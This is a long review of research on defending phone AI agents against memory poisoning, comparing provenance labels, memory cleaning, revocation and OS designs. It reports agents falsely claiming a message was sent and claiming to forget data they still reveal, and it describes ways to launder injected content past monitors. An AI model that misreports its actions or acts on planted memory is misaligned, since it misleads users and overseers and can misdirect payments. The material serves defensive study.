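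Louck tested the design with eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Without a defence, laundered attacks succeeded 68% of the time. With it, none succeeded in 192 trials of each of the three methods, and the agent completed every legitimate action that had proper confirmation. Legitimate actions that were based on outside content and lacked this confirmation always needed the user's approval. With Mem0, the memory system that rewrites each entry, half of the attacks succeeded against the undefended agent. The design stopped all attacks in 96 trials with Mem0 because the monitor kept the labels outside it.

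He also had a language model score each memory for signs of malice and varied the cut-off for blocking. The only cut-off that stopped every laundered attack also blocked every legitimate action. At cut-offs that blocked no legitimate actions, at least 26% of attacks got through.

### What the machine-checked proofs cover

A program checked Louck's proofs by examining every state that a small model of the system could reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement for two trusted sources. With the full design, none of the 3,270 reachable states allows outside content to cause a consequential action without confirmation or approval. When Louck removed the labelling at the time of writing, the program found a sequence of steps that broke this rule. It also found one when the decision depended on a memory's text or on a link that rewriting could break.

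A phone has far more than three memories. To extend the result, Louck used the program to check that no single step leads from a state that meets his safety conditions to one that breaks them. He then argued by hand that this holds for any number of memories and sessions. His argument is convincing for the system he models, but no program has checked the general case.

The proofs assume that every origin label is correct. If an attacker takes over an approved tool, the tool's output still gets a trusted label, which is one reason to require two sources. In a test where the attacker controlled two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. When the two sources shared an owner or supplier, the monitor counted them as one and stopped every attack.

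The model also ties each action to the memory that caused it, but on a phone the monitor has to work out which note supplied the account number. If it doesn't trace the number to an untrusted note, it allows the payment. An attacker could split the number across several notes, and a monitor that looks for matching text might miss it once the agent has put the pieces together. Louck lists this among the design's limitations and suggests attaching an unforgeable token to each value, but has not built that part.

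The guarantee doesn't cover the agent's answers to questions. A user might ask the agent for the landlord's account number and then type it into the bank's app. The agent has taken no action that the monitor could refuse, so the only protection is to show the source alongside the answer. A user who reads that the number came from an unknown sender two weeks ago at least has a reason to check with the landlord.

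### Following links between notes

In MemLineage, Ouyang and Hou give each memory a digital signature and store it in a log that makes later changes detectable. The signature proves who wrote the memory, but it isn't enough to detect laundering, because the agent did write the laundered note. They therefore also link each new memory to the ones in the agent's context at the time. Each link has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 that estimates how much the older memory influenced the new one.

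They number the trust levels from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number means less trust. A new memory *c* with parents *p* gets the level

trust(*c*) = max{trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ*}

where *τ* is a threshold. This is the least-trusted rule again, except that it ignores weak links. Ouyang and Hou prove that if every link in a chain from an untrusted source is above the threshold, the last memory in the chain is untrusted too. The proof moves along the chain one link at a time, so it guarantees nothing once a single link is too weak.

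Long chains can easily contain a weak link. In one test, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 0.7 times the weight of the one before, so the first five weights are about 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the label survives four rewrites and disappears at the fifth. If no link is above the threshold, MemLineage labels the new memory as trusted, so a stranger's claim could become trusted because the agent had rewritten it often enough.

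Ouyang and Hou acknowledge the risk. If a language model assigns the weights, an attacker might also manipulate it into assigning low ones. Developers can change the default to untrusted, but this causes more false alarms. They can also use MemLineage's simplest setting, which gives every memory in the context a weight of 1, so no link has a low weight.

Louck reports that 47% of laundered attacks succeed against defences that follow links, but he tested his own stand-in for MemLineage, in which summarising breaks the link. In the real system's simplest setting, the link from the landlord's message to the agent's summary would keep its full weight. The 68% success rate he reports against designs like CaMeL and FIDES also comes from a stand-in, which treats all memory as clean. These figures show how often attacks succeed when a defence loses the link or the label, but not how often the original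 systems lose them.

MemLineage's own tests are small. One test used scripted attacks and no live model. MemLineage stopped all three kinds of attack, while signatures alone stopped one. Another test used six banking tasks from AgentDojo, in a set-up the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable. Attacks succeeded six times without a defence and never with MemLineage.

MemLineage can also repair a payment instead of refusing it. If a trusted bill contains the landlord's account, the system can replace the recipient with that account and leave the other payment details unchanged. This would keep the rent from the attacker, but if the landlord had changed banks, the money would go to the old account. Asking the user would be better when two records disagree.

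### Tracing the influence afterwards

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, which records an agent's tool calls and memory operations but searches them for tainted paths only after the agent has acted. So it can't stop the rent payment, but it could show the user or an investigator that the account number came from a particular message.

NeuroTaint first adds a unique marker to outside content and checks whether the marker appears in a later action. It then checks for shared text and for passages with a similar meaning. If none of these checks finds a match, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have done the same without the outside content. This last step is meant to detect implicit flows, which TaintDroid couldn't follow, but it depends on the model's judgement.

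Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, half of which contained a real flow from an outside source to a sink. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real flows and wrongly flagged 16 of the other 200 scenarios. Ten of the 13 flows it missed involved heavy rewording or a long delay. FIDES found 108 of the real flows and wrongly flagged 106 of the other scenarios, but it is designed to control risky paths, not to establish whether particular content travelled along them. It also flagged nothing in four of the 20 agent frameworks, which may have more to do with how it was connected to them than with its design.

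Real flows are likely to be much rarer on a phone than in the benchmark. If one flow in 100 were real and the error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in ten would be correct. NeuroTaint therefore seems more useful for investigating a suspicious payment than for monitoring everything an agent does.

### The cost of labelling too much

The least-trusted rule is the easiest to enforce, but it labels more and more of the memory as the agent summarises. If 10% of entries are tainted and a summary draws on ten independent ones, the chance that at least one of the ten is tainted is

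1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

so about 65% of summaries become tainted. If the agent later combines ten of those summaries, and they are also independent, the result is almost certain to be tainted. The label then no longer helps the phone to distinguish a stranger's claim from something the user said.

Real entries are not independent. If most of the tainted entries concern a few subjects, such as deliveries and event invitations, summaries about other subjects may stay clean. But on a phone, where many memories come from messages, 10% could be a low estimate. A payment check that treats nearly everything as tainted would constantly require approval.

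PPMF reduces this problem by labelling individual claims, so one summary can contain nine trusted facts and one untrusted one. MemLineage can reduce it by ignoring weak links. Both methods depend on correctly tracing each part of the output to the input that produced it, and a mistake can remove a label that should have stayed. This finer tracking is safest for details that ordinary code can match exactly, such as an account number. For looser claims, such as a note that the user trusts a certain company, the least-trusted rule is safer, even though it will sometimes interrupt the user unnecessarily.

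## How can contaminated memory be cleaned?

Suppose the user phones the landlord before paying the rent and learns that the new account number is false. In the two weeks since the agent saved the number in a note, it has also copied it into a weekly summary and a profile of the user's regular bills. Deleting the original message doesn't remove the number from the note, the summary or the profile.

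Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how often information survives in this way. They had the language model Qwen2.5-7B write an agent's memory from long conversations containing 71 secrets, then made only the original messages unreadable. The memory still revealed 67 of the secrets.

### Where deleted information survives

Storage software makes copies too. Ameur and colleagues found from Mem0's code that when it deletes a memory, it writes the old text into a history table. Deleted text can also remain in unused parts of a database, in the search index and in backups. Text in an unused part of a database is mainly a privacy risk, because the agent never reads it. But the agent uses its summaries and search index, and restoring a backup brings back whatever the backup contains.

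Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, deleted a stored record while the agent was still working. The agent revealed the deleted information in 86% to 100% of episodes, as often as with no deletion, because the session's summaries and plans still contained it. When the researchers removed the text from its source instead, the agent never repeated the words. But in 80% of episodes it still acted on a preference the user had withdrawn, because its own summary had paraphrased it.

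Models also cache intermediate calculations to avoid reprocessing earlier text. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) warns that this cache can remain after a rollback that seemed complete. A scheduled task may keep running after someone deletes the memory that led to it. If the assistant stores its memory in the user's account, as Gemini does, cleaning one phone may leave the false entry available on the user's other devices.

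An agent can sometimes infer deleted information from remaining entries that never stated it. *MemCut* (2026) tests this with 456 secrets, each with a trail of related evidence. After the message that disclosed a secret was deleted, a language model could delete ten more messages from 20 candidates found by a search. A reader could still recover 39% to 76% of the secrets from the remaining messages, mainly because the search had missed relevant ones.

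### How much to delete

Cleaning contaminated memory means choosing between leaving some contamination behind and losing useful entries. Each method also requires records that the system kept before the attack.

| Method | What the system needs beforehand | What can survive | Useful memory lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete by source | A correct source label on every entry | Entries that have lost their label | Everything true from that source |
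| Delete everything derived from the source | A link from each entry to the material behind it | Entries with missing links | Summaries that also contain other facts |
| Roll back to an earlier state | A clean copy that the agent can't change | Copies outside the rollback | Everything learned since the copy |
| Quarantine for human review | A way to hide entries from every search | Entries that nobody suspects | Nothing permanently, if the reviewer is right |
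| Full reset | A list of every place that holds memory | Copies in any place not on the list | Everything |

Deleting everything derived from a source is the most thorough way to clean without a reset, but it can remove a surprising amount. Ameur and colleagues count everything the model saw while writing a memory as a possible influence on it. If a memory draws on *f* messages and the user deletes a random fraction *p* of all messages, the memory survives with probability of about

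(1 − *p*)ᶠ

With *f* = 4 and *p* = 0.01, this is 0.96, so about 4% of memories disappear. With *f* = 100, about 63% disappear. The measurements followed the same pattern. Deleting 1% of messages removed 3.8% of memories when the model had written them from four messages at a time, and 73% when it had summarised whole sessions and could also read earlier summaries.

Later cleaning takes much less computation if the system writes memories from a few messages at a time. The agent in these tests also answered questions better with memories written this way. The system can rebuild a lost summary from the remaining messages, using one model call for each affected session or group of messages.

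The Linera system doesn't have to find derived memories to make them unreadable. It encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything in the model's context when the memory was written. Destroying the key to one message makes every memory derived from it unreadable, including copies in backups. In the test with 71 secrets, an attacker with every file and the current keys recovered none of them. But if a second message contained the same false number, forgetting the first would not remove it.

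Rollback works best when someone notices the attack quickly. In all ten trials of one injection attack, *ElephantAgent* (2026) restored the last clean checkpoint after an auditing model correctly identified the step where the hostile text entered. The median restoration took 1.8 seconds. In the rent example, a rollback would also erase two weeks of legitimate memories.

The backup also has to be out of the agent's reach. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested eight attacks that made an agent damage its own files. Protected backups allowed recovery from all eight, but some attacks also destroyed backups that the agent could reach. Every successful restore lost the one legitimate update that the researchers had made since the backup.

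Few systems offer rollback at all. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

For a session still in progress, Yao and colleagues restore the state from just before the hostile text arrived and repeat the later steps without it. If the session has *T* steps and the text arrived at step *τ*, they prove that exact cleaning can require repeating

*T* − *τ* + 1

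steps. If the text arrived at step 90 of 100, the agent repeats 11 steps instead of all 100. The result was indistinguishable from a full reset in their tests and needed up to nine times less recomputation. The system must have saved checkpoints, everything the agent observed and a record of where each piece of content came from. The proof also assumes that the agent has done nothing irreversible since step *τ*.

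### Can an agent clean its own memory?

In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) had agents save hostile content during ordinary tasks, then asked them to repair their memories without telling them which entry was bad. A repair counted as successful only if the hostile content was gone or harmless and every required useful memory remained.

The agents dealt with the hostile content in 86% of poisoned cases but kept all the useful memories in only 63%. They did both in 56%. A test that checked only for the hostile content would have made the repairs look much better than they were.

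The table shows the average share of successful repairs across three language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5.

| Memory system | With OpenClaw | With Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own memory files | 68% | 45% |
| Mem0 | 62% | 51% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 60% | 41% |
| A-MEM | 90% | 31% |

A-MEM was the easiest memory system to repair with OpenClaw and the hardest with Hermes, so a phone maker would need to test memory systems in its own agent before choosing one. The researchers ran each case once per configuration. A language model judged the repairs, and its judgments across the whole benchmark matched human labels about 91% of the time.

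### The memorywire recovery test

memorywire is a common format for memory operations that records a source for each entry. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, used it to compare seven cleaning procedures on PurgeBench, a benchmark he also created. The test adds 30 hostile entries to a memory, applies a procedure and measures what remains.

The entries fall into five classes: direct, laundered, dormant, procedural and entangled. An entangled entry contains a hostile instruction inside an otherwise legitimate memory from a trusted source. The recovery score is

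RC = [2 × ER × UR / (ER + UR)] × RR

where ER measures how much contamination the procedure removes, UR how much useful memory it keeps, and RR how well the memory resists the contamination coming back. The part in brackets is the harmonic mean of ER and UR, which is low if either is low. Doing nothing scores 0 because ER is 0, and wiping everything scores 0 because UR is 0. A procedure with 0.8 for both would score 0.8 if nothing came back, but only 0.6 if RR were 0.75.

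Deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored 0.64, the best of the seven procedures. It removed all the classes except the entangled one. Content detectors from Agent Memory Guard, a tool by the security organisation OWASP, scored 0.036, little better than doing nothing. These detectors look for signs of injection and leaked secrets, while the benchmark uses plausible false statements. The memorywire paper doesn't give scores for the other five.

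Deletion by source removed the laundered entries, so they must have kept a usable source label. But when agents wrote their own memories in Xu and colleagues' tests, almost all the entries lost their true source. Deletion by source would do much worse on such a memory.

No procedure removed any entangled entries, which mix correct information with malicious content, while preserving the rest of the memory. For example, a trusted note might give the landlord's correct phone number but also contain an instruction to send future rent to the attacker. Deleting by source would keep the whole note because its source is trusted. Deleting the note would remove the instruction but lose the phone number. An automatic cleaner would have to separate the phone number from the instruction and recognise which one to remove.

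memorywire's recovery tool therefore quarantines trusted entries that seem to contain instructions, so that a person can review them. It can preview its changes, and by default the user can restore what it removes. Munirathinam suggests cutting out only the hostile part of an entry, but has not built this. Labels on individual claims, as in PPMF, might help if the two claims came from different sources. The 0.64 is also the result of one developer testing his own format on his own small benchmark, so it is better evidence for the ranking of source labels above content detectors than for the success rate on a real phone.

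### Entries that remain in use after revocation

Many memory systems mark an outdated entry as revoked instead of deleting it. This preserves the history and lets someone reverse a mistake, but the system must also stop giving the entry to the agent. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether five systems stop giving revoked entries to the agent.

The September study used nine scenarios, most of them about workplace rules. In one, an old rule allowed staff to send personal data to outside companies, and a new rule prohibited it. The researchers stored both rules, asked an ordinary question and recorded whether the agent chose the action that only the old rule allowed. They tested nine language models, running each one ten times per scenario.

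In one set of tests, the researchers marked the old rule as revoked themselves or updated it using the system's own method. In the other, they gave the system plain text describing the change, and it had to recognise that the old rule no longer applied.

| Memory system | After a direct update | Revocations recorded from plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned the revoked rule every time; unsafe action in 44.2% of trials | 4 of 9 |
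| Mem0, set to include expired entries | Returned the revoked rule every time; unsafe action in 42.1% of trials | 0 of 9 |
| Mem0, default setting | Hid the revoked rule | 0 of 9 |
| LangMem | Deleted the old rule | 0 of 9 |
| Cognee | Deleted the old rule | 0 of 9 |
| Zep | Did not allow this test | 6 of 9, but did not show the application which rules it had revoked |

(The abstract states that no system enforces revocation by default, but Mem0's default setting did hide the entries that the researchers had marked.)

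Graphiti and the altered version of Mem0 always ranked the revoked rule above its replacement. The agent received only the text of the two rules, which didn't indicate which one was current. Instructing the agent to disregard outdated facts reduced the rate of unsafe actions only from 43% to 37%. Removing revoked entries before they reached the agent reduced the rate to zero in 1,620 trials.

That filter works only if the marks are correct. Shen and colleagues also built a guard that compares the retrieved entries and, when two conflict, withholds the older one. When the systems had to recognise changes from plain text, the guard prevented every unsafe action with Mem0. With Zep, it reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 of 810 trials. With Graphiti and Cognee, it made the results slightly worse because it sometimes hid current facts.

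The false account number could cause the same problem after the user has reported it. A source check wouldn't catch an outdated entry that came from the user, so the system also needs to check whether each entry is still valid when retrieving it.

### Provisional memories

Cleaning is easier if the agent can't treat every new note as fact. In Li, Wang and colleagues' *MemTX* (2026), a new entry stays provisional until it passes checks on the source's authority, the writer's confidence, and whether the entry has expired, conflicts with another entry, or relies on material that has been revoked. MemTX can block irreversible actions while entries are provisional.

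If the user had already supplied the landlord's account number, MemTX would probably reject a different number from a less authoritative source. If the two sources had equal authority, it would quarantine the new number for the user to review. But if the memory contained no earlier number, MemTX could accept a false one as long as the agent expressed enough confidence in it.

When someone revokes an entry, MemTX follows the recorded links to everything derived from it. It revokes derived beliefs and quarantines summaries and profiles until the system can rebuild them. It also logs any actions that need reversing or can't be reversed.

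MemTX correctly handled 76% to 96% of 90 test cases, depending on the language model. Sixty of the cases contained traps and 30 were legitimate tasks. It beat all eight alternatives on four of the five models, but on the fifth, GPT-5.5, one alternative scored 78% to MemTX's 76%. In a separate test of 24 refund tasks, MemTX prevented every harmful refund with all the models. On 56 harder cases, it succeeded in 88% to 93% with four models and 52% with one model.

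Every system failed on one group of hard cases, in which an agent copied private content into a shared summary without recording its source, then acted on the summary. MemTX can repair only recorded links, and here the agent was responsible for declaring them. Automatically linking each memory to everything in the model's context would solve much of this problem, but cleaning would then remove a larger number of useful memories.

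### A separate store for trusted memory

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, propose keeping the agent's notes in a candidate store that the agent does not load automatically. The software around the model promotes a note to trusted memory only if the note has an approved format, source and scope, carries limited authority and expires soon enough. The model can suggest a note but can't approve it. Free-form instructions, commands and permission changes fail the format check.

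This should make cleaning easier because most contamination would stay in the candidate store, and any that was promoted would eventually expire. But a format check doesn't verify that an account number is correct. If the approved formats include payment details and the software trusts the source, it could still promote a false number.

The researchers tested restricted promotion together with three other protections on one agent framework, and report that the combination blocked all their attacks without disrupting legitimate work. They give no success rates, so it is unclear how much restricted promotion contributed. They also acknowledge that restricted promotion limits what the agent can remember. An approved format might have room for a preferred airline but not for a complicated reason for avoiding a particular airport.

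### Checks each time memory is used

*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) puts memory protection in a small monitor that the model can't bypass. It is modelled on the memory management unit, the hardware that checks a program's access to a computer's memory. ClawMMU labels each memory with its owner, its origins, the tasks that may use it and the actions it can be used to justify. Anything the model writes has the lowest authority until the owner approves it.

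ClawMMU also gives each source a revocation counter. Suppose the landlord message has counter 0 when the agent summarises it, and the summary records that number. When the user reports the message as false, the message's counter rises to 1. The next time the agent retrieves the summary, the monitor detects the mismatch and stops relying on the summary's old label. It can still let the model read the summary as untrusted evidence, but the agent can't use the account number in a payment without the owner's approval.

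This works for copies in caches, indexes and old checkpoints, because the monitor checks copies when they are used and doesn't have to find them in advance. The current counters are stored outside the checkpoints, so a rollback can't reset them. Unlike Linera, ClawMMU doesn't make the old text unreadable, so the model could still repeat the false number in an answer.

ClawMMU is only a design so far, and Hu and colleagues have not tested it. Its rule for standing permissions could be inconvenient on a phone. A permission to pay the rent every month would apply only if no untrusted content had entered the context in which the agent proposed the payment, so the agent would have to ask the user again if that context included even one unrelated, untrusted message.

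### What a phone's owner can remove

Asking an assistant to forget something does not reliably clean its memory. Ohrimenko (2026) found in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* that current language models fail to delete information on request, even when they claim to have forgotten it. Yao and colleagues found that an agent told to forget something could seem to comply when asked a single question, but it revealed the information every time when they tried six different ways to extract it.

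Deleting the stored entry with a memory control is safer than telling the agent in chat to forget it, but this may leave summaries or earlier conversations in place. After an attack like SafeBreach's on Gemini, the owner would need to remove the false name and the daily task, then check that the changes apply to the whole account.

For an ordinary user, the most useful control would list each memory with its source, its date and anything the assistant had derived from it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that any claim of recovery list the derived items the system repaired and tested, and those it couldn't reach. A message that says only "memory deleted" doesn't show the user where the memory came from or whether anything derived from it remains.

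### Payments and messages

Cleaning memory can't reverse a payment or unsend a message. If the agent has already paid the false landlord, the user has to contact the bank. If it has sent out private information, deleting the agent's copy doesn't remove the recipient's.

A rollback can repeat the damage. If the system restores a checkpoint from before a payment, the agent may have no record of having paid and may pay again. *ACRFence* (2026) points out that the agent may word the second request slightly differently, so the receiving service treats it as new. A rollback can also restore old permissions. In two attempts, agents reused a single-use approval after a rollback when the service kept no record of used approvals, while a service that kept such a record rejected the reuse. Records of payments and used approvals therefore have to be kept outside the memory that the system rolls back.

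## How well do redesigned phone operating systems hold up in tests?

A phone could provide permission checks, identity checks and memory labels for every agent it runs, instead of leaving them to each agent's developer. Three designs build such protections into the operating system. Aura routes requests between agents through a kernel that checks them, and AOHP is a modified Android that keeps private data out of the agent's view. Both have published test results, but AgentKernel, a newer design by part of the Aura team, has none yet.

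### Aura against Doubao

Zou and colleagues compared Aura with two versions of Doubao, Standard and Pro, on 80 tasks from the benchmark in *MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2024). Thirty-five of the tasks were low-risk, such as setting an alarm, and 45 were high-risk.

Only ten of the high-risk tasks involved prompt injection, such as a text message with instructions for the agent to sell the user's shares. The other 35 had no outside attacker, and the danger came from the user's own request or from the material involved, for example when the user asks the agent to share a photo that happens to show a credit card.

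| | Doubao Standard | Doubao Pro | Aura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk tasks completed, of 35 | 26 | 27 | 33 |
| Harmful tasks carried out, of 45 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Injection tasks that succeeded, of 10 | 0 | 0 | Not reported |
| Average time per low-risk task | 441 seconds | 513 seconds | 69 seconds |

(The paper's introduction puts Doubao's rate of harmful outcomes at over 50%, while its results give 40% to 42%. The higher figure fits the 35 tasks without injection.)

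The difference in harmful outcomes is too large to be due to chance, and Aura still completed all but two of the ordinary tasks. In one failure, the agent misread a reply and repeated the same call until it hit the 800-second limit. In the other, the language model that checks sensitive actions blocked a harmless one.

### Where the improvement came from

Both versions of Doubao resisted all ten injection tasks, so Aura could not have done better on those tasks. The paper doesn't specify which two harmful tasks Aura carried out. If both were injections, Aura did worse than Doubao against the attack that most of Aura's design is meant to stop.

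Zou and colleagues suspect that Doubao had only learned to recognise known attacks. As evidence, they describe a task in which the user asks the agent to fill in the gaps in a memo, which turns out to contain instructions for making an illegal substance. Doubao filled them in and Aura refused. But the user had asked for the missing text, so Doubao failed to refuse a harmful request, which is little evidence of whether it would follow instructions planted by a third party. Their suspicion is still reasonable, because the benchmark has been public since 2024, its injected texts are simple, and ten failed attacks can't rule out a success rate of 26%.

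Doubao's failures were mostly in two other categories, unethical tasks and private information. The Standard version carried out nine of 15 unethical tasks and mishandled private information in seven of 13 tasks. The Pro version carried out ten of the unethical tasks and mishandled private information in five of the 13. Both versions failed three of four tasks about bias and one of four about offensive content. One task counts in two of these categories.

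The paper explains how Aura handled three cases that Doubao got wrong. Aura's text filter and action-judging model caught the first, the memo. In the second, the user asked the agent to forward a memo that contained a passcode and a note not to share it, and the action-judging model stopped the message. In the third, the user wanted to comment on a post that turned out to be hate speech, and the social media app's own agent refused. Each time, a component had to interpret the content and block the action. The paper doesn't attribute any of the three results to the memory labels or the permission ceilings.

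A separate checking model may therefore account for much of the gain. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o detected the danger in 92% of high-risk tasks when they showed it the risky content and asked about it, but dealt with the danger in only 36% when operating the phone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a smaller gap, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had none. They also found that prompting GPT-4o to consider safety before each action raised its refusals of high-risk tasks from 6% to 36%, while it completed almost as many low-risk tasks as before. A company could add a prompt or a checking model to an ordinary phone agent without redesigning the operating system.

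Aura's test can't separate these explanations because Aura and Doubao differed in several ways at once. Aura ran on a simulated phone with Gemini 3 Flash and used mock app interfaces that returned clear results. Doubao used its own model and had to read screens. In one task, it got stuck because a list of Bluetooth devices kept refreshing. In another, it reported that it had sent a message from a phone with no SIM card, although the screen showed that sending had failed. Structured interfaces would avoid both mistakes even without any security checks. The most useful comparison would be between Aura and the same model using the same mock interfaces with Aura's kernel switched off.

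Zou and colleagues also argue that better models won't fix screen-based agents, because Pro did little better than Standard. But they don't know which models the two versions use, and a difference of one task in each group is weak evidence for or against this claim.

The tests provide even less evidence about memory. Each MobileSafetyBench task starts from a prepared phone and ends when the agent finishes, refuses, asks for consent or runs out of steps. That is too short for a false note to pass through several summaries and return weeks later. The researchers also never switched off Aura's memory labels to measure their effect.

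### AOHP on ordinary Android apps

Zhao and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, giving the same agent, OpenClaw, 30 tasks on both AOHP and ordinary Android. The tasks used real apps, such as a calendar, a notes app and a text editor, and the agent got partial credit for each checkpoint it reached.

Average completion was 75.56% on AOHP and 54.44% on ordinary Android. The agent fully solved 20 tasks on AOHP and 13 on ordinary Android. It fully solved 11 tasks on both systems, nine only on AOHP, and two only on ordinary Android.

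On the 11 tasks that both systems completed, AOHP cut token use by 51.55%, from 7.1 million to 3.4 million, and total time from 34 minutes to 19. Excluding failed attempts is fair because an agent that gives up early may use fewer tokens and less time. But these 11 tasks are probably the easier ones, so the savings on harder tasks could differ.

The team wrote the tasks itself, and some of them suit AOHP's features. For example, AOHP stores notifications that would otherwise disappear before the agent could read them, and one of the six groups of tasks tests whether the agent can act on a notification. This feature could also help an attacker, because it preserves hostile notifications too. In one task, the agent waits for a colleague's text message, checks the calendar, then replies and schedules a meeting. A hostile message could arrive the same way, but none of the 30 tasks includes one.

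The security tests used a payment app that the researchers built for the purpose, with its sensitive fields already marked. AOHP passed all five checks:

- The agent saw references instead of account, card and phone numbers.
- Ordinary buttons and files worked without extra approval.
- Transfers, payment confirmations and the sharing of sensitive files required the user's consent.
- AOHP refused requests that its declared policy didn't cover.
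- It removed private details from transaction alerts and kept their labels.

These results are good evidence that AOHP enforces the labels a developer gives it. They don't show how well its detection rules find private data in unlabeled apps, which include almost every app people use today.

The tests also cover privacy controls, which are only part of a defence against injection. If a stranger sent a message instructing the agent to make a transfer, AOHP would prompt the user first, and the user would have to notice that something was wrong. AOHP might not prompt the user at all if the stranger instructed the agent to send a misleading reply containing no private data.

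### AgentKernel

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends Aura's approach to agents in general, including those that write software. It is a separate design from Aura's Agent Kernel, despite the similar name.

An agent under AgentKernel can reach its language model, tools and stored data only through three adapters, and the kernel checks everything that passes through them. The kernel labels incoming text by source, then screens it with pattern rules, a language model that looks for manipulation, and a detector for attacks spread over several messages.

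The agent's permissions are those that every party allows:

*S*_eff = *S*_dev ∩ *S*_ops ∩ *S*_ctx

*S*_dev is what the developer declared, *S*_ops is what the operator grants and *S*_ctx is what the current context permits. The symbol ∩ keeps only what appears in all three, so even a careless operator can't give an agent more than its developer declared. For example, if the developer declares contacts, calendar and payments, the operator grants contacts and calendar, and the current task calls only for the calendar, the agent gets only the calendar.

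AgentKernel labels each memory according to the parts of the session that support it, much as PPMF labels individual claims. If a session includes a preference the user stated, a private email and a public web page, the preference can stay trusted. By the paper's own account, an attacker could write text that blurs the boundary between sources, and a false memory might then get too much trust.

Before a tool runs, the kernel lists the files and network addresses the tool may use. It enforces the list through eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small checking programs inside the operating system's kernel. The paper presents this as a backstop in case a memory label is wrong. Like Aura's list of approved domains, it probably wouldn't stop a payment to a false landlord through the bank's real app.

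Afterwards, AgentKernel compares the agent's plan and claims with a record of what happened. This should catch mistakes like Doubao's false report that it had sent a message.

None of this has been measured yet. Zou and colleagues say performance and security tests of AgentKernel are pending. They rate it against six other systems, but the ratings are their own judgements, based on criteria they drew from AgentKernel's design.

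### How the three compare

| | Aura | AOHP | AgentKernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| App compatibility | Each app needs its own agent or a structured interface | Runs Android apps and falls back on their screens | Agents must send all access through the adapters |
| Measured time per task | 69 seconds, with mock interfaces | 103 seconds, on the 11 shared tasks | None |
| When it interrupts the user | New permissions, private data going to the cloud, untrusted data in sensitive actions, doubtful actions | Purchases, transfers and other sensitive uses of private data | Some ambiguous or high-impact actions |
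| What has to work correctly | The registry, the kernel, the model that judges actions, and each app's own content checks | The modified Android, the data vault, the detection rules and the policy labels | The registry, the kernel, the adapters, eBPF and two language-model checkers |

AOHP is the closest to practical use because it works with existing apps, though Zhao and colleagues leave support for apps with unusual graphics or defences against automation to future work. Aura needs developers to rebuild how their apps communicate with agents. It also needs trustworthy information about what the phone is doing, and Zhang and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that platform interfaces providing an unspoofable account of the system's state "do not currently exist". Aura's evaluation used mock interfaces that supplied reliable answers, so it did not test one of the harder parts of building the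 system.

AgentKernel's guarantees hold only if the agent has no route to its model, tools or data except through an adapter. On a phone, screen taps would also have to go through an adapter, or a hijacked agent could use the apps directly.

The two times in the table aren't comparable, because the tasks were different and mock interfaces don't wait for a real service. Neither team measured how much of the delay came from its security checks. Aura has a fast mode that skips the slowest checks and a stricter mode that runs them all, and the paper doesn't report which mode produced its results.

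None of the tests counted how often the agent interrupted the user. In Aura's evaluation, an attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the harmful instruction, so stopping to ask the user counts as a safe result. The paper doesn't report how many of Aura's 43 safe results were refusals and how many were questions. If 20 were questions and a hurried user approved them all, harmful outcomes would rise from two to 22. Doubao's scores could have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that AOHP needs approval requests that users can understand and that don't interrupt them too often.

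All three designs trust a lot of software. The AgentKernel paper lists no language models among the trusted components in its security analysis, but its limitations section includes two language-model checkers. Adaptive attackers have beaten similar classifiers, so the pattern rules, permission checks and eBPF limits would have to contain the damage when a checker makes a mistake.

### What a fuller test would need

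A stronger experiment would run the same agent and model on ordinary Android and on each redesigned system, using real apps. Attackers would get many attempts and could revise their messages after each failure. Aura's evaluation had ten injection tasks, but researchers would need to see a particular attack fail about 300 times in a row to be 95% confident that it works less than 1% of the time.

The experiment would also have to track the agent's memory over weeks of use. Researchers could send the agent a false account number on the first day, have it handle ordinary messages and write its usual summaries, and ask it to pay the rent in the third week. They could replay these sessions quickly instead of waiting three weeks. They would check whether the payment went to the attacker and whether the number still had its untrusted label at each step.

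Testers would then repeat the attacks with each defence switched off in turn. If attacks succeeded no more often without the memory labels, the labels might be useless, or the action-judging model might be stopping the same attacks. Running each defence alone would help tell which. For every version, testers would also need to count the legitimate tasks blocked and the questions put to the user, preferably with real users answering.

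The AgentKernel team plans to do some of this work: use MobileSafetyBench and other benchmarks, measure how well memory labeling holds up against deliberately confusing text, and try attacks that exploit several layers at once.

The teams that built Aura and AOHP produced all the results described here, so tests by outside researchers would add confidence. No outside re-test of Aura seems to have appeared. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) discusses Aura's design but does not repeat its tests. Zhao and colleagues have released AOHP's source code, which should make its results easier to check. Repeating Aura's comparison would be harder because the Doubao versions it used predate the consumer release of September 2026.
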